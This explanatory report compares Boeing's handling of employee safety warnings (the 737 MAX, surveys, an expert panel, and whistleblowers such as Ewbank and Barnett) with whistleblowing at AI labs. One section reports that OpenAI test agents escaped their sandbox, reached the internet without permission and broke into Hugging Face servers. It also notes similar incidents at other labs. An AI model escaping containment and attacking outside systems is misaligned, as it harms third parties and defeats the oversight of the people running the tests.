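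The acquittal means that prosecutors failed to prove that Forkner had schemed to defraud Boeing's customers. FAA officials still did not know of the redesign when they agreed to his request. If the defense was right, Forkner wrote to the FAA in March 2016 without having received the information he most needed to pass on, which would also be suppression even if nobody lied.

### The mocking messages released in January 2020

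Boeing made many of Forkner's messages public on January 9, 2020, in a release of more than 100 pages. Other messages in the release drew more attention. In 2017 one employee wrote that the MAX was "designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys." In 2018 another asked a colleague whether they would put their family on an aircraft flown by pilots trained in a MAX simulator, and added, "I wouldn't." The colleague agreed. A third employee wrote that God had not yet forgiven them for the "covering up" they did the previous year.

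Boeing apologized to the FAA, Congress, its airline customers and the public, and called the messages "completely unacceptable." It also said that they mostly concerned the early days of its MAX simulators, which experts had since tested repeatedly, and that the simulators worked. This is a fair point about many of the messages, since a defective simulator poses a different danger from a defective aircraft.

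The jokes are weaker evidence of suppression than their fame suggests. Nobody in them asks a manager to do anything, so they don't show a manager overruling anyone. People also exaggerate when they complain to friends at work. The jokes do suggest that some employees shared serious doubts with each other in writing. If they never raised those doubts with anyone in charge, the warning stopped at the first of the five points, before a manager could ignore it. But only a selection of the messages was released, and the same employees may also have filed formal reports.

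### Ed Pierson and the Renton factory

Ed Pierson, a retired naval officer who had commanded a squadron, was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the 737 MAX. On June 9, 2018, he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 program, to ask for a meeting about safety. He wrote that pressure to keep to the production schedule was harming quality, that "all my internal warning bells are going off," and that for the first time in his life he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing airplane.

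Campbell met Pierson five weeks later. Pierson told the House committee that he had told Campbell the military would temporarily halt production if it had safety problems like Renton's, and that Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to increase production and rehired retired employees to keep the line moving. The email was written at the time, but the account of Campbell's reply comes from Pierson's testimony in December 2019, after both crashes, and the committee describes the reply as alleged.

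Boeing has responded that no authority investigating the crashes found that factory conditions contributed to them. This is persuasive for Lion Air, because the faulty sensor was a refurbished part that a mechanic in Indonesia had fitted the day before the crash. Pierson was warning about hurried assembly, and MCAS was a design flaw, so the crashes do not prove him right as they did the engineers. Better support for his warning came in January 2024, when a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. US investigators found that the aircraft had left Renton without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. But this happened more than five years after his email, and one such failure cannot establish what the factory was like in 2018.

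### OpenAI's warnings and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI has had nothing like the MAX investigation, but one serious incident made people look for earlier warnings. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but the agents escaped and reached other organizations' systems and parts of OpenAI's own network. They ran code on 41 servers at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), which summarizes the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

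The technical report describes two missed signs. Around the end of May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and communicating in a way nobody had planned. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. The employees on call traced it to the agents and decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded, "with the benefit of hindsight," that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response." The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not know the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the hack.

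OpenAI chose what to put in its report, as Boeing did with its 2020 release, but there was some outside scrutiny. The independent evaluator METR took part in the investigation, and two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI later fired had worked on it, the researchers say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). Alabama's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI.

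On September 29, *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face incident, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said that the company added no security protocols. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of the *Times* article and argues that the emails would be the leading exhibit in any lawsuit over the incident. Marcus is a longstanding critic of the company, but his prediction is plausible, and a lawsuit might also make the full exchange public.

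*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), Yang Liang's Chinese account of the *Times* report, includes OpenAI's response. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He added that the company needs to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development while it strengthened protections for research and testing. As Yang relays it, the response neither denies nor explains the exchange with the two employees.

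The emails match the incident only in part. The monitoring worked on June 27, when a tool raised the alarm and people looked at it, but they misjudged whether to stop. The second breakout fits the employees' warning better, because OpenAI learned of it from the victim. The incident alone does not prove that executives ignored anyone. Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models hacked real companies during tests, and The Philadelphia Inquirer traced the problem in those cases to a contractor that had mistakenly allowed the models onto the internet.

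Other accounts make the reported reply easier to believe. Two OpenAI employees told the *Times* that colleagues had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company either ignored them or acted very slowly, Yang reports. In 2024 members of OpenAI's safety team said they had felt pressure to rush the tests of an earlier model, GPT-4 Omni, to meet a launch date in May. The company fitted the testing into a week and had sent invitations to the launch party before testing began, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. These accounts also come from anonymous staff who had a reason to talk to a reporter, and employees whose concerns were answered well would have had less reason to do so.

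In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems that could have exposed all of its employees' internal conversations. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a shared channel that it was regrettable the researchers had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the flaw. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. His irritation may have been about their methods, which companies often restrict for good reason, so the message is weak evidence of how he would have treated an employee who gave a similar warning.

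### How the answers compare

| Who wrote to whom | What they raised | Reason in the reply | What changed | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing engineer to two test pilots, 2012 | Whether to rate an MCAS failure catastrophic | No reply published | Nothing, as Boeing kept the lower rating | Unclear inside Boeing, suppressed toward the FAA |
| Boeing engineer to colleagues, 2015 | Whether one bad sensor could mislead MCAS | No reply published | Nothing | Unclear |
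| Two Boeing engineers to colleagues, 2016 | Faulty readings and repeated activation | MCAS would shut down, and pilots could cope | A small adjustment to when MCAS activates | Overruled inside Boeing, suppressed toward the FAA |
| Pierson to Campbell, 2018 | Halting production at Renton | Boeing has to make a profit, by Pierson's account | Boeing raised production | Probably suppressed |
| Two OpenAI employees to executives, 2026 | Poor monitoring of models in tests | Tests had to meet release dates | No new protocols, by the employees' account | Probably suppressed |

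In 2016 the Boeing engineers' colleagues answered them with claims about the aircraft and its pilots that were wrong but testable. The reported replies to Pierson and to the OpenAI employees were about money and dates, and did not address whether the factory was cutting corners or the monitoring was adequate. Managers are entitled to decide that a deadline matters more than a risk, and that would count as overruling, but they first have to assess how large the risk is. Neither reply, as reported, includes such an assessment. The judgments on these two cases are qualified with "probably" because one reply comes from memory and the other from a newspaper's paraphrase, and a longer version of either conversation could change them.

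OpenAI has since responded differently to internal concerns at least once. Yang reports that on September 28, the day before the *Times* published its article, the company announced it would delay its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. By then the public knew about Hugging Face and state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its documents, so ignoring the researchers would have been much riskier for the company than ignoring the two employees had been months earlier.

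## Surveys and reviews of whether staff feel free to speak

An email shows how a manager answered one engineer, but not how many others had the same experience. Boeing has surveyed its authorized representatives about pressure several times since 2016, and an outside panel later interviewed Boeing employees at length. Much less is public about the AI labs.

### Boeing's 2016 survey

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives about undue pressure, and 523 had responded by November 28. Boeing summarized the results in slides that the U.S. House of Representatives (2020) later printed in a hearing record. The slides omit the number of people surveyed, so the response rate can't be calculated from them.

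Of those who answered, 39 percent said they had perceived "potential undue pressure." That is about 204 people if everyone answered the question. Most of them said it had happened a few times, a fifth said once, and 4 percent said frequently. Among all respondents, 24 percent had experienced undue pressure from beyond their direct reporting line, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

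In their comments, respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and senior managers, and said that direct managers tended to understand the rules better. They also described confusion over their two roles. Boeing relied on senior engineers to develop cheaper ways of showing that a design complied with FAA rules, and some of them then had to approve the result as authorized representatives. The slides advised managers to have someone else develop the cheaper methods and to consider having representatives report to someone outside the program. Boeing began to separate the two reporting lines in 2021, after both crashes.

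Boeing did not include the survey in the documents it formally produced for Congress. An individual gave it to investigators, according to Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* (2019), which relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report. When members of Congress asked Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, about the 39 percent, he emphasized that 97 percent of respondents understood the process for reporting undue pressure. But employees can understand that process and still be afraid to use it. John Hamilton, then the chief engineer, gave a more relevant answer, saying that Boeing trained managers in how to treat representatives and that the FAA had audited the company's follow-up and agreed with it.

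The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote that 39 percent believed they had experienced undue pressure, which is stronger than what the survey asked. The slides also define undue pressure broadly. It includes threats over salary and "shopping" for a representative who will agree with management, but also giving a representative too little time, so someone who was only overworked could have answered yes. Some respondents wanted a neutral option, which the survey lacked. In the comments, respondents singled out the 787 and a services division as areas of concern, so the survey is weak evidence about the MAX, although the committee used it in its account of that aircraft.

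Some of the answers seem to contradict each other. Ninety percent said they were comfortable raising undue pressure with their management. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19 percent were both comfortable raising it and worried about the consequences. They may have trusted their own managers but not the executives above them, which would fit the comments.

The FAA interviewed about 50 representatives around the same time and, by Boeing's account, found no case of undue pressure that the company had failed to address. However, some survey respondents said representatives handled such pressure themselves without reporting it. A review of how a company dealt with complaints would miss those cases.

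### Later surveys of the same group

Boeing repeated the survey in 2019. In 2022 it hired an outside firm, Integrity Lab, and the FAA helped develop the questions. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* (2022) compares those two surveys, and Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) gives results from the later ones. By then Boeing called the representatives ODA unit members and called undue pressure "interference." A dash means these sources give no figure.

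| Year | Who ran the survey | Response rate | Perceived pressure or interference | Feared consequences or retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | – | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing | 60% | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| 2022 | Integrity Lab | 71% | 13.9% | 24.1% |
| 2023 | – | – | 12.1% | – |
| 2024 | Outside company | 67% | 8.9% | – |
| 2025 | – | 62% | – | – |

By far the largest fall, from 40.1 to 13.9 percent, came when both the surveyor and the questions changed. Levin reports in *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* that 35 percent of Boeing employees raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence in the FAA's own mid-2021 survey. That complaint is broader than interference, but if the problem was that common in 2021, either Boeing made most of its progress within a year or the new questions account for much of the fall. The decline from 13.9 to 8.9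 percent is smaller but more believable, because Boeing presents those figures as answers to the same question about the previous 12 months.

Nonresponse adds more uncertainty. If a share *r* of the people asked respond, and a share *p* of those report interference, the true figure for the whole group lies between *rp* (if no nonrespondents experienced interference) and *rp* + 1 − *r* (if all of them did). That range is 24 to 64 percent for 2019 and 10 to 39 percent for 2022. Neither extreme is likely, but even the direction of the error is hard to guess, because people under pressure may be either less or more likely than others to answer a company survey. Boeing's response rates have slipped since 2022 but are good by the usual standard, which Integrity Lab's founder, Eugene Soltes, puts at 30 to 40 percent.

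The surveys also leave out most employees. They go to roughly 1,000 unit members at a company that has trained more than 182,000 employees in safety and quality. They also exclude people who have resigned, so if a representative leaves because of interference, the next survey's results will look slightly better. Aviation Week noted that Boeing seemed to be compiling results by location and job function, which can help locate a problem but might make a respondent at a small site worry about being recognized.

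In 2022 more people feared retaliation than had encountered interference, so at least 10 percent of respondents were afraid without having encountered interference themselves. Their fear could be a chilling effect or could come from older experiences, and it isn't possible to tell which from the figures. Boeing's summary of the 2024 survey gives no figure for fear of retaliation. For 2025 the company reports a statistically significant improvement in perceptions of interference since 2022 but no percentage, so it is unclear whether those perceptions improved or worsened after 2024.

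### The expert panel of 2024

After the crashes, Congress passed a law ordering a wider review of Boeing. A panel of experts, including NASA specialists in human factors and safety culture, began work in March 2023 and finished in February 2024. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* draws on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys by the company and two unions, and more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long. The panel spoke to FAA staff and to Boeing employees at every level, from line workers to a board member.

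The panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company. Boeing described a "safety journey" since the crashes, with a new board committee, new training and a campaign called Seek, Speak & Listen. The panel thought Boeing paid attention to "Speak" but little or none to "Seek" and "Listen." It also asked for evidence that Boeing put safety above all other priorities, and found none that matched Boeing's description. Many employees did not know about the safety culture program or its purpose, and people in all kinds of roles doubted that the changes would last.

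These are impressions from interviews, but the panel also calculated that product safety accounted for about 4 percent of Boeing's annual incentive award for 2022. That is hard to reconcile with the company's policy at the time that safety was its "top priority," although Boeing may have changed the formula since, and an executive can care about safety without a bonus for it.

The panel explained how retaliation could happen but did not estimate how often it did. A manager who set an employee's pay, promotions and discipline might also investigate a safety report from within the same reporting chain, and some employees hesitated to report for that reason. The panel thought that Boeing's reorganization had reduced the opportunities to retaliate against unit members, but that managers could still do so through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed. Some engineers formally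 had a new supervisor but still answered to the old one. Some unit members also said that their leaders had begun to treat them differently, or that their assignments had changed without their asking.

Panel members told the Senate in April 2024 that some employees had not received an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing responded that it strictly prohibits retaliation. The same month, SPEEA (2024), the union that represents Boeing's engineers, alleged that a manager had admitted rating two engineers poorly because managers on the 777 and 787, who had been forced to resubmit their work, asked him to. If the union's account is right, this is much better evidence of retaliation than a missed raise, which can have other causes, because the manager gave his reason.

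The conditions of the review could have biased it in either direction. Boeing arranged the logistics of the interviews, and some employees mentioned that its lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. But the panel put the burden of proof on Boeing, so some of its findings are only that it could not verify something. The panel members had signed a nondisclosure agreement with Boeing that kept proprietary material out of their report, so readers cannot check the documents behind the findings and must guess how many people "some" and "many" refer to.

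The FAA nevertheless agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and said it was tracking the completion of each one, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Forty-four of the recommendations were for Boeing alone. Boeing has since described every action it took in response as complete or substantially underway. This self-assessment measures what the company has done more than whether employees are less afraid.

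### Speak Up and the rise in reports

Boeing launched Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports, in 2019. The expert panel found that employees distrusted its anonymity, were unsure which of the company's several reporting systems to use, and preferred to take concerns to their managers. Managers did not consistently enter these concerns into Boeing's safety management system, the formal process for tracking hazards, so a concern could go no further than the manager. The panel could not verify that anyone dealt with these concerns systematically.

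In April 2024 SPEEA also said that members doubted Boeing's internal channels were anonymous, and that some did not know where to report anonymously. The union wanted a joint reporting program with Boeing and the FAA, and accused the company of countering with a proposal that would limit outside oversight of Speak Up. SPEEA was arguing for its own proposal, but the panel reached a similar conclusion about anonymity and recommended joint programs at all Boeing sites.

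Boeing then changed the portal. The company says employees can now follow the status of their reports, which addresses the panel's complaint that people often never learned the outcome. Boeing also says that it no longer assigns a report to the direct manager of the person who filed it, and that it ensures a third party handles the report. This reduces the conflict of interest, though a rule about direct managers would not by itself exclude a more senior manager in the same chain.

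Reports through Speak Up rose by 220 percent from 2023 to 2024, and by 2025 they were nearly four times the 2023 level. Boeing takes the increase as a sign of growing trust.

It may be right, but employees may also have seen more problems. Suppose they saw 1,000 problems in 2023 and reported 10 percent of them, or 100. They could have filed 320 reports the next year by reporting 32 percent of 1,000 problems or 10 percent of 3,200. The first would be good news, but the second would be alarming. Boeing made several changes in 2024 that would raise the share of problems reported. It trained nearly 160,000 employees in identifying and reporting hazards, paused work to discuss safety, and made the portal easier to use. But the Alaska Airlines panel failure also happened that year, and employees may have looked harder for defects afterward or taken the ones they knew about more seriously.

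More detail could help separate these explanations. A larger share of named reports, for example, would suggest more trust, while a rise made up mostly of anonymous reports could mean that people had more to say but were still afraid. Boeing lets employees see data on the outcomes of reports, but its public account gives the growth in volume without saying how many reports were upheld or how many were anonymous.

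An all-staff survey in 2025 suggests that fear of speaking up persisted. Airways reported that employees found it hard to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, and that 42 percent had confidence in senior leaders' ability to make decisions, communicate direction and respond to concerns. Only 27 percent would highly recommend Boeing as a place to work, although 67 percent were proud to work there. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing sets new values after ‘brutal’ employee feedback*, chief executive Kelly Ortberg shared the results at staff meetings and called them an opportunity to understand what the company needed to do. Boeing was more open about these results than about those of its 2016 survey. The low confidence in senior leaders also resembles the 2016 complaint that pressure came from above the direct manager.

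### What is known about the AI labs

No frontier AI lab appears to have published an internal survey like Boeing's. Some may have run one without publishing it, as Boeing did in 2016, when its survey stayed private until someone gave it to Congress. Without such a survey, outsiders cannot tell how many of a lab's safety testers have felt pressure to finish an evaluation before a launch, whether that pressure came from their managers or from executives, or how many testers saw a problem and kept quiet. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives in 2026 about poor monitoring may have spoken for a handful of colleagues or for most of the people who test models.

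The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. The questions cover what concerns employees could raise, what stops them, and how their company evaluates a concern. As of June 2026, the survey page was still open for responses and showed no results.

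When AIWI publishes its results, they will be harder to interpret than Boeing's. Boeing could calculate a response rate because it had a list of the people it wanted to ask, whereas AIWI relies on whoever hears about the survey and chooses to take it. Every question is optional, including which company the person works for, and AIWI does not intend to compare companies. This protects respondents, but readers may not be able to tell from the results whether one lab is worse than another. To keep out impostors, AIWI asks questions that only insiders could answer and looks for suspicious patterns in how people fill in the form. On its page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says that it monitors metadata on survey completion. This may just be careless wording, but a nervous employee could reasonably decide not to take the survey because of it.

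Companies may object to outside surveys of their staff. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI ran a campaign asking the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. The account comes from AIWI and does not name the company, so it is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. A company can also have legitimate reasons to object when outsiders contact its staff.

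AIWI's *AI Companies* states that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. This resembles what the expert panel found at Boeing, but AIWI relied on conversations with insiders, who may be more critical than their colleagues. AIWI also reviewed six AI and technology cases with named whistleblowers. In all six, the whistleblowers had tried internal channels first, and some change at the company followed. That counts against the idea that whistleblowers rush to the press. Because the review covers only people who went public, it doesn't show how often internal channels fail. It also doesn't show that going public usually works, since a disclosure that changed nothing is less likely to become well known.

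The labs' written policies are easier to examine, where they are public. At the end of July 2025, AIWI (2025) said that OpenAI was the only frontier lab to have published its whistleblowing policies, and that it had done so after public pressure in 2024. Transformer has since written that some leading AI companies now publish their policies and embrace legal protections such as California's SB 53, while others have a reputation for cracking down on dissenters.

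AIWI distinguishes two levels of openness. At Level 1, a company publishes its policy, including the reporting channels, the protections for people who use them and how it investigates reports. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence that the system works, such as how many reports it received and resolved and what improved as a result. Employees can use a Level 1 policy to check what the company has promised before deciding whether to report, and can hold the company to it afterward, but the policy is not evidence that anyone uses the channels. OpenAI had already published its policies when the two employees wrote to its executives. It is not known whether they also used the formal channel or, if not, why.

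Boeing's experience also suggests caution about Level 1. In 2016 almost all of its representatives understood the process for reporting undue pressure, but more than a quarter feared the consequences of using it. Level 2 figures would be more informative, but they would need a staff survey alongside them, because a lab might receive no reports in a year either because nothing was wrong or because staff were unwilling to report problems.

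## Whistleblower complaints and testimony at Boeing

Complaints and testimony can describe what happened to individual people, often with dates, job titles and quotations from documents, while a survey can only count how many fear retaliation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) collected several such accounts from Boeing, the FAA and an engine maker, and more Boeing employees have come forward since.

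### The Senate report of 2021

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report under Chair Maria Cantwell and released it in December 2021. They interviewed seven whistleblowers several times over a period of months and collected written statements. All seven agreed to be named. Four had worked for Boeing: Curtis Ewbank; Martin Bickeboeller, who was still a senior engineer there; Ed Pierson, who had warned about the Renton factory; and Joe Jacobsen, who had spent 11 years there before joining the FAA. The others were two more FAA engineers, one of them retired, and Richard Kucera, who had led part of the unit that did delegated certification at GE Aviation.

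The committee concluded that managers did not listen to the engineers who did the technical work during the certification of the 737 MAX and the 787. For example, Michael Collins, who worked at the FAA for more than 29 years, said that an FAA specialist had warned that the 787's lithium-ion battery could cause an uncontrolled fire, and had proposed putting it in a steel container that vented outside the aircraft. FAA managers overruled the specialist, and Boeing's ODA unit found the battery design compliant. After battery fires, the FAA grounded the 787 and required a fix that included such a container.

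The committee also found that schedule pressure had caused quality problems among the 787's suppliers, and it reported Pierson's description of "relentless" pressure at Renton. At GE, Kucera identified 20 to 30 discrepancies in the GE9X, the engine for Boeing's 777X, that the company had to resolve before going ahead. He said his supervisor then threatened to fire him for putting the schedule at risk. Kucera gave the committee a "coaching plan" from GE that warned of action "up to and including termination." GE described the issue as one of performance.

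All seven had approached the committee themselves. Engineers whose managers listened had no reason to do so, so the report cannot establish how often managers ignored their engineers. An FAA inquiry in 2021 is a partial check, because the agency approached Boeing's staff itself. It interviewed 32 people and told Boeing that the company's culture "appears to hamper members of the ODA unit from communicating openly with the FAA." One respondent described being called into meetings where an expert from the aircraft program would explain why the respondent's position was flawed and why there was no need to involve the FAA, and reported often having to resist this.

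### Curtis Ewbank and synthetic airspeed

Boeing hired Ewbank in 2010, and part of his job was to study past crashes and design cockpit features that might prevent similar ones. He and several colleagues wanted the MAX to have synthetic airspeed. An airliner normally measures its airspeed with small tubes on the fuselage, which a bird strike or a blockage can disable. Synthetic airspeed is a second figure that a computer calculates from other data, such as the angle of attack and the aircraft's weight. If the two figures disagree, the system can reject the data and stop automated functions from using it.

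In a 2019 ethics statement that the Senate Commerce Committee later published, Ewbank described three attempts to get the idea approved. Engineers first included it in a study of the MAX's new air data computer, but managers approved the study without it. The engineers then proposed a separate study, which a manager rejected as too expensive. Finally, they took the idea to the MAX's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, who rejected it, citing cost and the possible effect on pilot training. Ewbank's manager also told him that Boeing made changes only after fatal accidents, so a long list of 737 incidents with unreliable air data would persuade nobody.

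Boeing's files support some of this. The House Transportation Committee quotes a February 2013 email in which a technical pilot warned that making synthetic airspeed standard "would likely jeopardize the Program directive to maintain Level B training." A March 2014 Boeing document recommended the system for the MAX at the next appropriate software update, and *Boeing whistleblower* (2019) reports that a Boeing vice president signed it. Neither document records Teal's decision. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, told the House committee that he had not known of any effort to install synthetic airspeed, but that Boeing sometimes refused changes because of schedule, cost or "functionality that wasn't required."

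Ewbank left Boeing in 2015 in protest at the MAX's design. He returned in November 2018 to work on the 777X and filed his ethics complaint the following April, seven weeks after the second MAX crash. He wrote that he and his colleagues feared retaliation, but he did not describe any retaliation against himself. His main objection was that managers overruled safety proposals such as synthetic airspeed.

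Two of his other allegations are closer to suppression. In one, he wrote that company lawyers told his group not to write down any assessment of what might have led to an accident. Lawyers have a reason to give this advice, since victims' families could use such a document in court, but it also makes it harder for the people designing the next aircraft to learn from a crash.

The other allegation is that Boeing withheld information from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA knew of five events in which a 737's automatic throttle had disconnected during an approach and the crew had not responded properly. It asked Boeing whether there had been more. Ewbank and a colleague searched Boeing's databases and found five more that may have had the same cause. According to Ewbank, his managers decided not to tell EASA because the events had not come through the formal safety program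 and Boeing would fix the problem itself. He conceded that this "may not be completely unethical," but the allegation is still serious because EASA had asked Boeing directly. Ewbank identified the internal document that contained Boeing's reply, so investigators did not have to rely on his memory alone.

Ewbank's most quoted line is weaker evidence than it looks. In a June 2020 letter to the Senate committee, he wrote that his manager had told him in 2015, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." The manager seems less callous in Ewbank's 2019 statement, where the manager appears to be explaining what kind of evidence the company would accept and may have disliked the rule as much as Ewbank did. Both versions rely on Ewbank's memory of a conversation several years earlier.

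Boeing told CNN (2019) that it gives internal complaints "thorough consideration" and does not comment on their substance or existence. Ewbank's former colleagues disagreed about his technical claim. Rick Ludtke, an engineer who had worked on the proposal, told Gates and colleagues there was "a very good chance" that synthetic airspeed would have prevented the crashes. Ray Craig, a former chief pilot on the MAX, called Ewbank "very sharp, very dedicated" but said that safety had been the top priority and that the system was not as ready as its supporters thought.

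Ewbank himself wrote that nobody could say for certain whether synthetic airspeed would have prevented the crashes. When he and his colleagues proposed it, MCAS was milder and needed two kinds of sensor reading to activate. Boeing could also have protected the later version more simply, by comparing the two angle-of-attack sensors. The documents are good evidence that cost and training counted against a safety improvement, but much weaker evidence that the improvement would have saved anyone on the two flights.

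Ewbank complained internally, so no tribunal had to rule on his claims. The FBI interviewed him, according to The Herald, and he gave House investigators details of his allegations. In response to his 2020 letter, the FAA said it would "carefully consider all recommendations" for improving certification, Air Freight News reported.

### John Barnett and the 787 factory

John Barnett worked for Boeing for 32 years, 17 of them as a quality manager, and moved to its 787 factory in South Carolina in 2010. His job was to make sure the factory recorded every defect and repair. In January 2017 he filed a federal retaliation complaint, and he retired that March on what he said was medical advice. Barnett's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) details his allegations. His lawyers wrote it to win a case, so it presents events in the way most favorable to him.

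Barnett alleged that workers took parts from one aircraft to finish another without recording it, and that managers wanted to write off lost defective parts without investigating. In 2014 he found that fasteners in the floor were shedding titanium slivers up to three inches long onto wiring and electrical equipment. He said a manager told him to drop the issue because removing the ceiling panels to clean up the slivers would cost too much and might damage the panels. When he insisted, Boeing put another manager in charge.

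In 2016 Barnett found that 75 of 300 emergency oxygen bottles did not work when tested. He concluded in his complaint that a quarter of the bottles on 787s in service would fail in an emergency, but the test does not show this, because the bottles were in an area where the factory set parts aside for review and may have been in worse condition than the ones it installed. According to the complaint, Boeing gave three different explanations, including that the bottles were already empty and that handling had damaged them. One of these may have been right, but a 25 percent failure rate called for an investigation even if it applied only to those 300 bottles. Barnett said that managers removed him from the investigation he was pressing for.

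Barnett raised his concerns with managers, human resources and Boeing's ethics office. By his account, Boeing sometimes agreed with him. After his team complained about a manager in 2012, Boeing demoted that manager for unethical behavior. In 2014 the ethics office upheld his complaint that another manager was ignoring violations of procedure, although he says nothing changed. In 2016 Boeing upheld his report that a manager had taken a defective part from a scrap bin for installation on an aircraft. But when he complained of retaliation that October and asked for an investigator from outside the factory, Boeing gave the case to local staff, who found it unsubstantiated.

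Barnett's strongest evidence of retaliation is that he was criticized for putting problems in writing. In his July 2014 performance review, Boeing told him to deal with problems face to face "instead of using e-mail to express process violations." In a 60-day corrective plan, it told him to "stop using e-mail to argue or stress a point or quality requirement." In September a senior manager emailed him that documenting problems in writing had helped lower his score. His rating had fallen to 15, below the minimum of 18 for satisfactory work. He wrote at the time, "Leadership wants nothing in e-mail so they maintain plausible deniability."

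A quality manager is supposed to put violations in writing, so his managers marked him down for something close to the central duty of his job, and the complaint quotes them doing so. They may only have been tired of arguing. The same review said that he reopened issues that others thought they had settled, and some managers would rather talk through a disagreement than argue by email.

Other parts of Barnett's case are less certain. He said that Boeing blocked him from three transfers. When he sought a job in New Orleans, the hiring manager told him she wanted different skills, human resources said she wanted experience with government contracts, and Boeing later gave the government a third reason. Changing explanations are suspicious, but they can also come from people who were not involved in the decision. As evidence that Boeing blocked another transfer, Barnett cited a manager who said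 he had been told that "John Barnett is not going anywhere." Barnett also learned of an email that listed him among 49 "Quality Managers to get rid of." If the list existed, it probably included many people who had never complained about safety, so it is weak evidence that he was listed for his complaints.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which reviews such complaints first, sided with Boeing, according to WeMoral's *John Barnett*. The case then went to a judge at the Department of Labor. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Troubled by Death of Boeing Whistleblower, KKC Compiles Case’s Legal Docket* lists a May 2022 order denying Boeing's motion to dismiss part of the case. The order let the claims proceed but did not mean that the judge believed them. Newsday reported that a hearing was due in June 2024.

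Barnett died in Charleston on March 9, 2024, during the period of his deposition in the case. Charleston County (2024) released the coroner's final determination that May. The coroner's report, by O'Neal and Butler (2024), gives the manner of death as suicide. It notes that Barnett was under chronic stress related to the lawsuit, had anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, and was grieving for his wife. Police also said that his longstanding mental health problems had intensified in connection with the legal proceedings.

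Barnett's lawyers continued the retaliation case for his estate, which also filed a wrongful death suit on March 19, 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The estate accused Boeing of a "campaign of harassment, abuse, and intimidation." The two sides announced a settlement that May, before Boeing had answered the suit in court (Newser). Boeing would pay at least $50,000, and the parties had also agreed to a "full, final and confidential settlement" (Claims Journal, 2025). Boeing denied that anything it did or failed to do had contributed to Barnett's death (AVweb, *Boeing Reaches $50K Deal in Whistleblower Case*). The company says it reviewed and addressed the issues he raised several years ago.

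The settlement did not determine whether the family's accusation was true. Its size doesn't indicate this either, because the total may be larger than the public figure, and companies pay to end weak cases as well as strong ones. If Barnett had lived and his retaliation case had reached its hearing, the managers who wrote his reviews might have had to explain them under oath.

### Martin Bickeboeller and Sam Salehpour

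Whether an engineer was right about a defect and whether the engineer suffered retaliation are separate questions. Bickeboeller's case is unusual because a regulator ruled on the technical question.

Bickeboeller joined Boeing in 1987, and from 2008 to 2011 he was responsible for checking that the 787's suppliers kept to its approved design. He found that some wing parts specified by Boeing's engineers were missing from the list used to build the wing, and sometimes from the wing itself. The FAA later confirmed this. He filed internal complaints in 2009 about several large sections of the aircraft. By his account, Boeing managers often wanted a quick fix without finding the cause, so the same violations kept happening. He said one ethics inquiry concluded that Boeing and its suppliers did not have to follow procedures until the FAA approved production.

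The Senate Commerce Committee reports that Boeing removed Bickeboeller from the 787 program before that approval in August 2011, and that he received poor performance ratings. He said that removals happened when the procedures he was enforcing threatened the delivery schedule. In 2014 he took his concerns about suppliers to the FAA, which investigated, confirmed them and required Boeing to correct the problems. He told the committee in 2020 that neither Boeing nor the FAA had done enough since.

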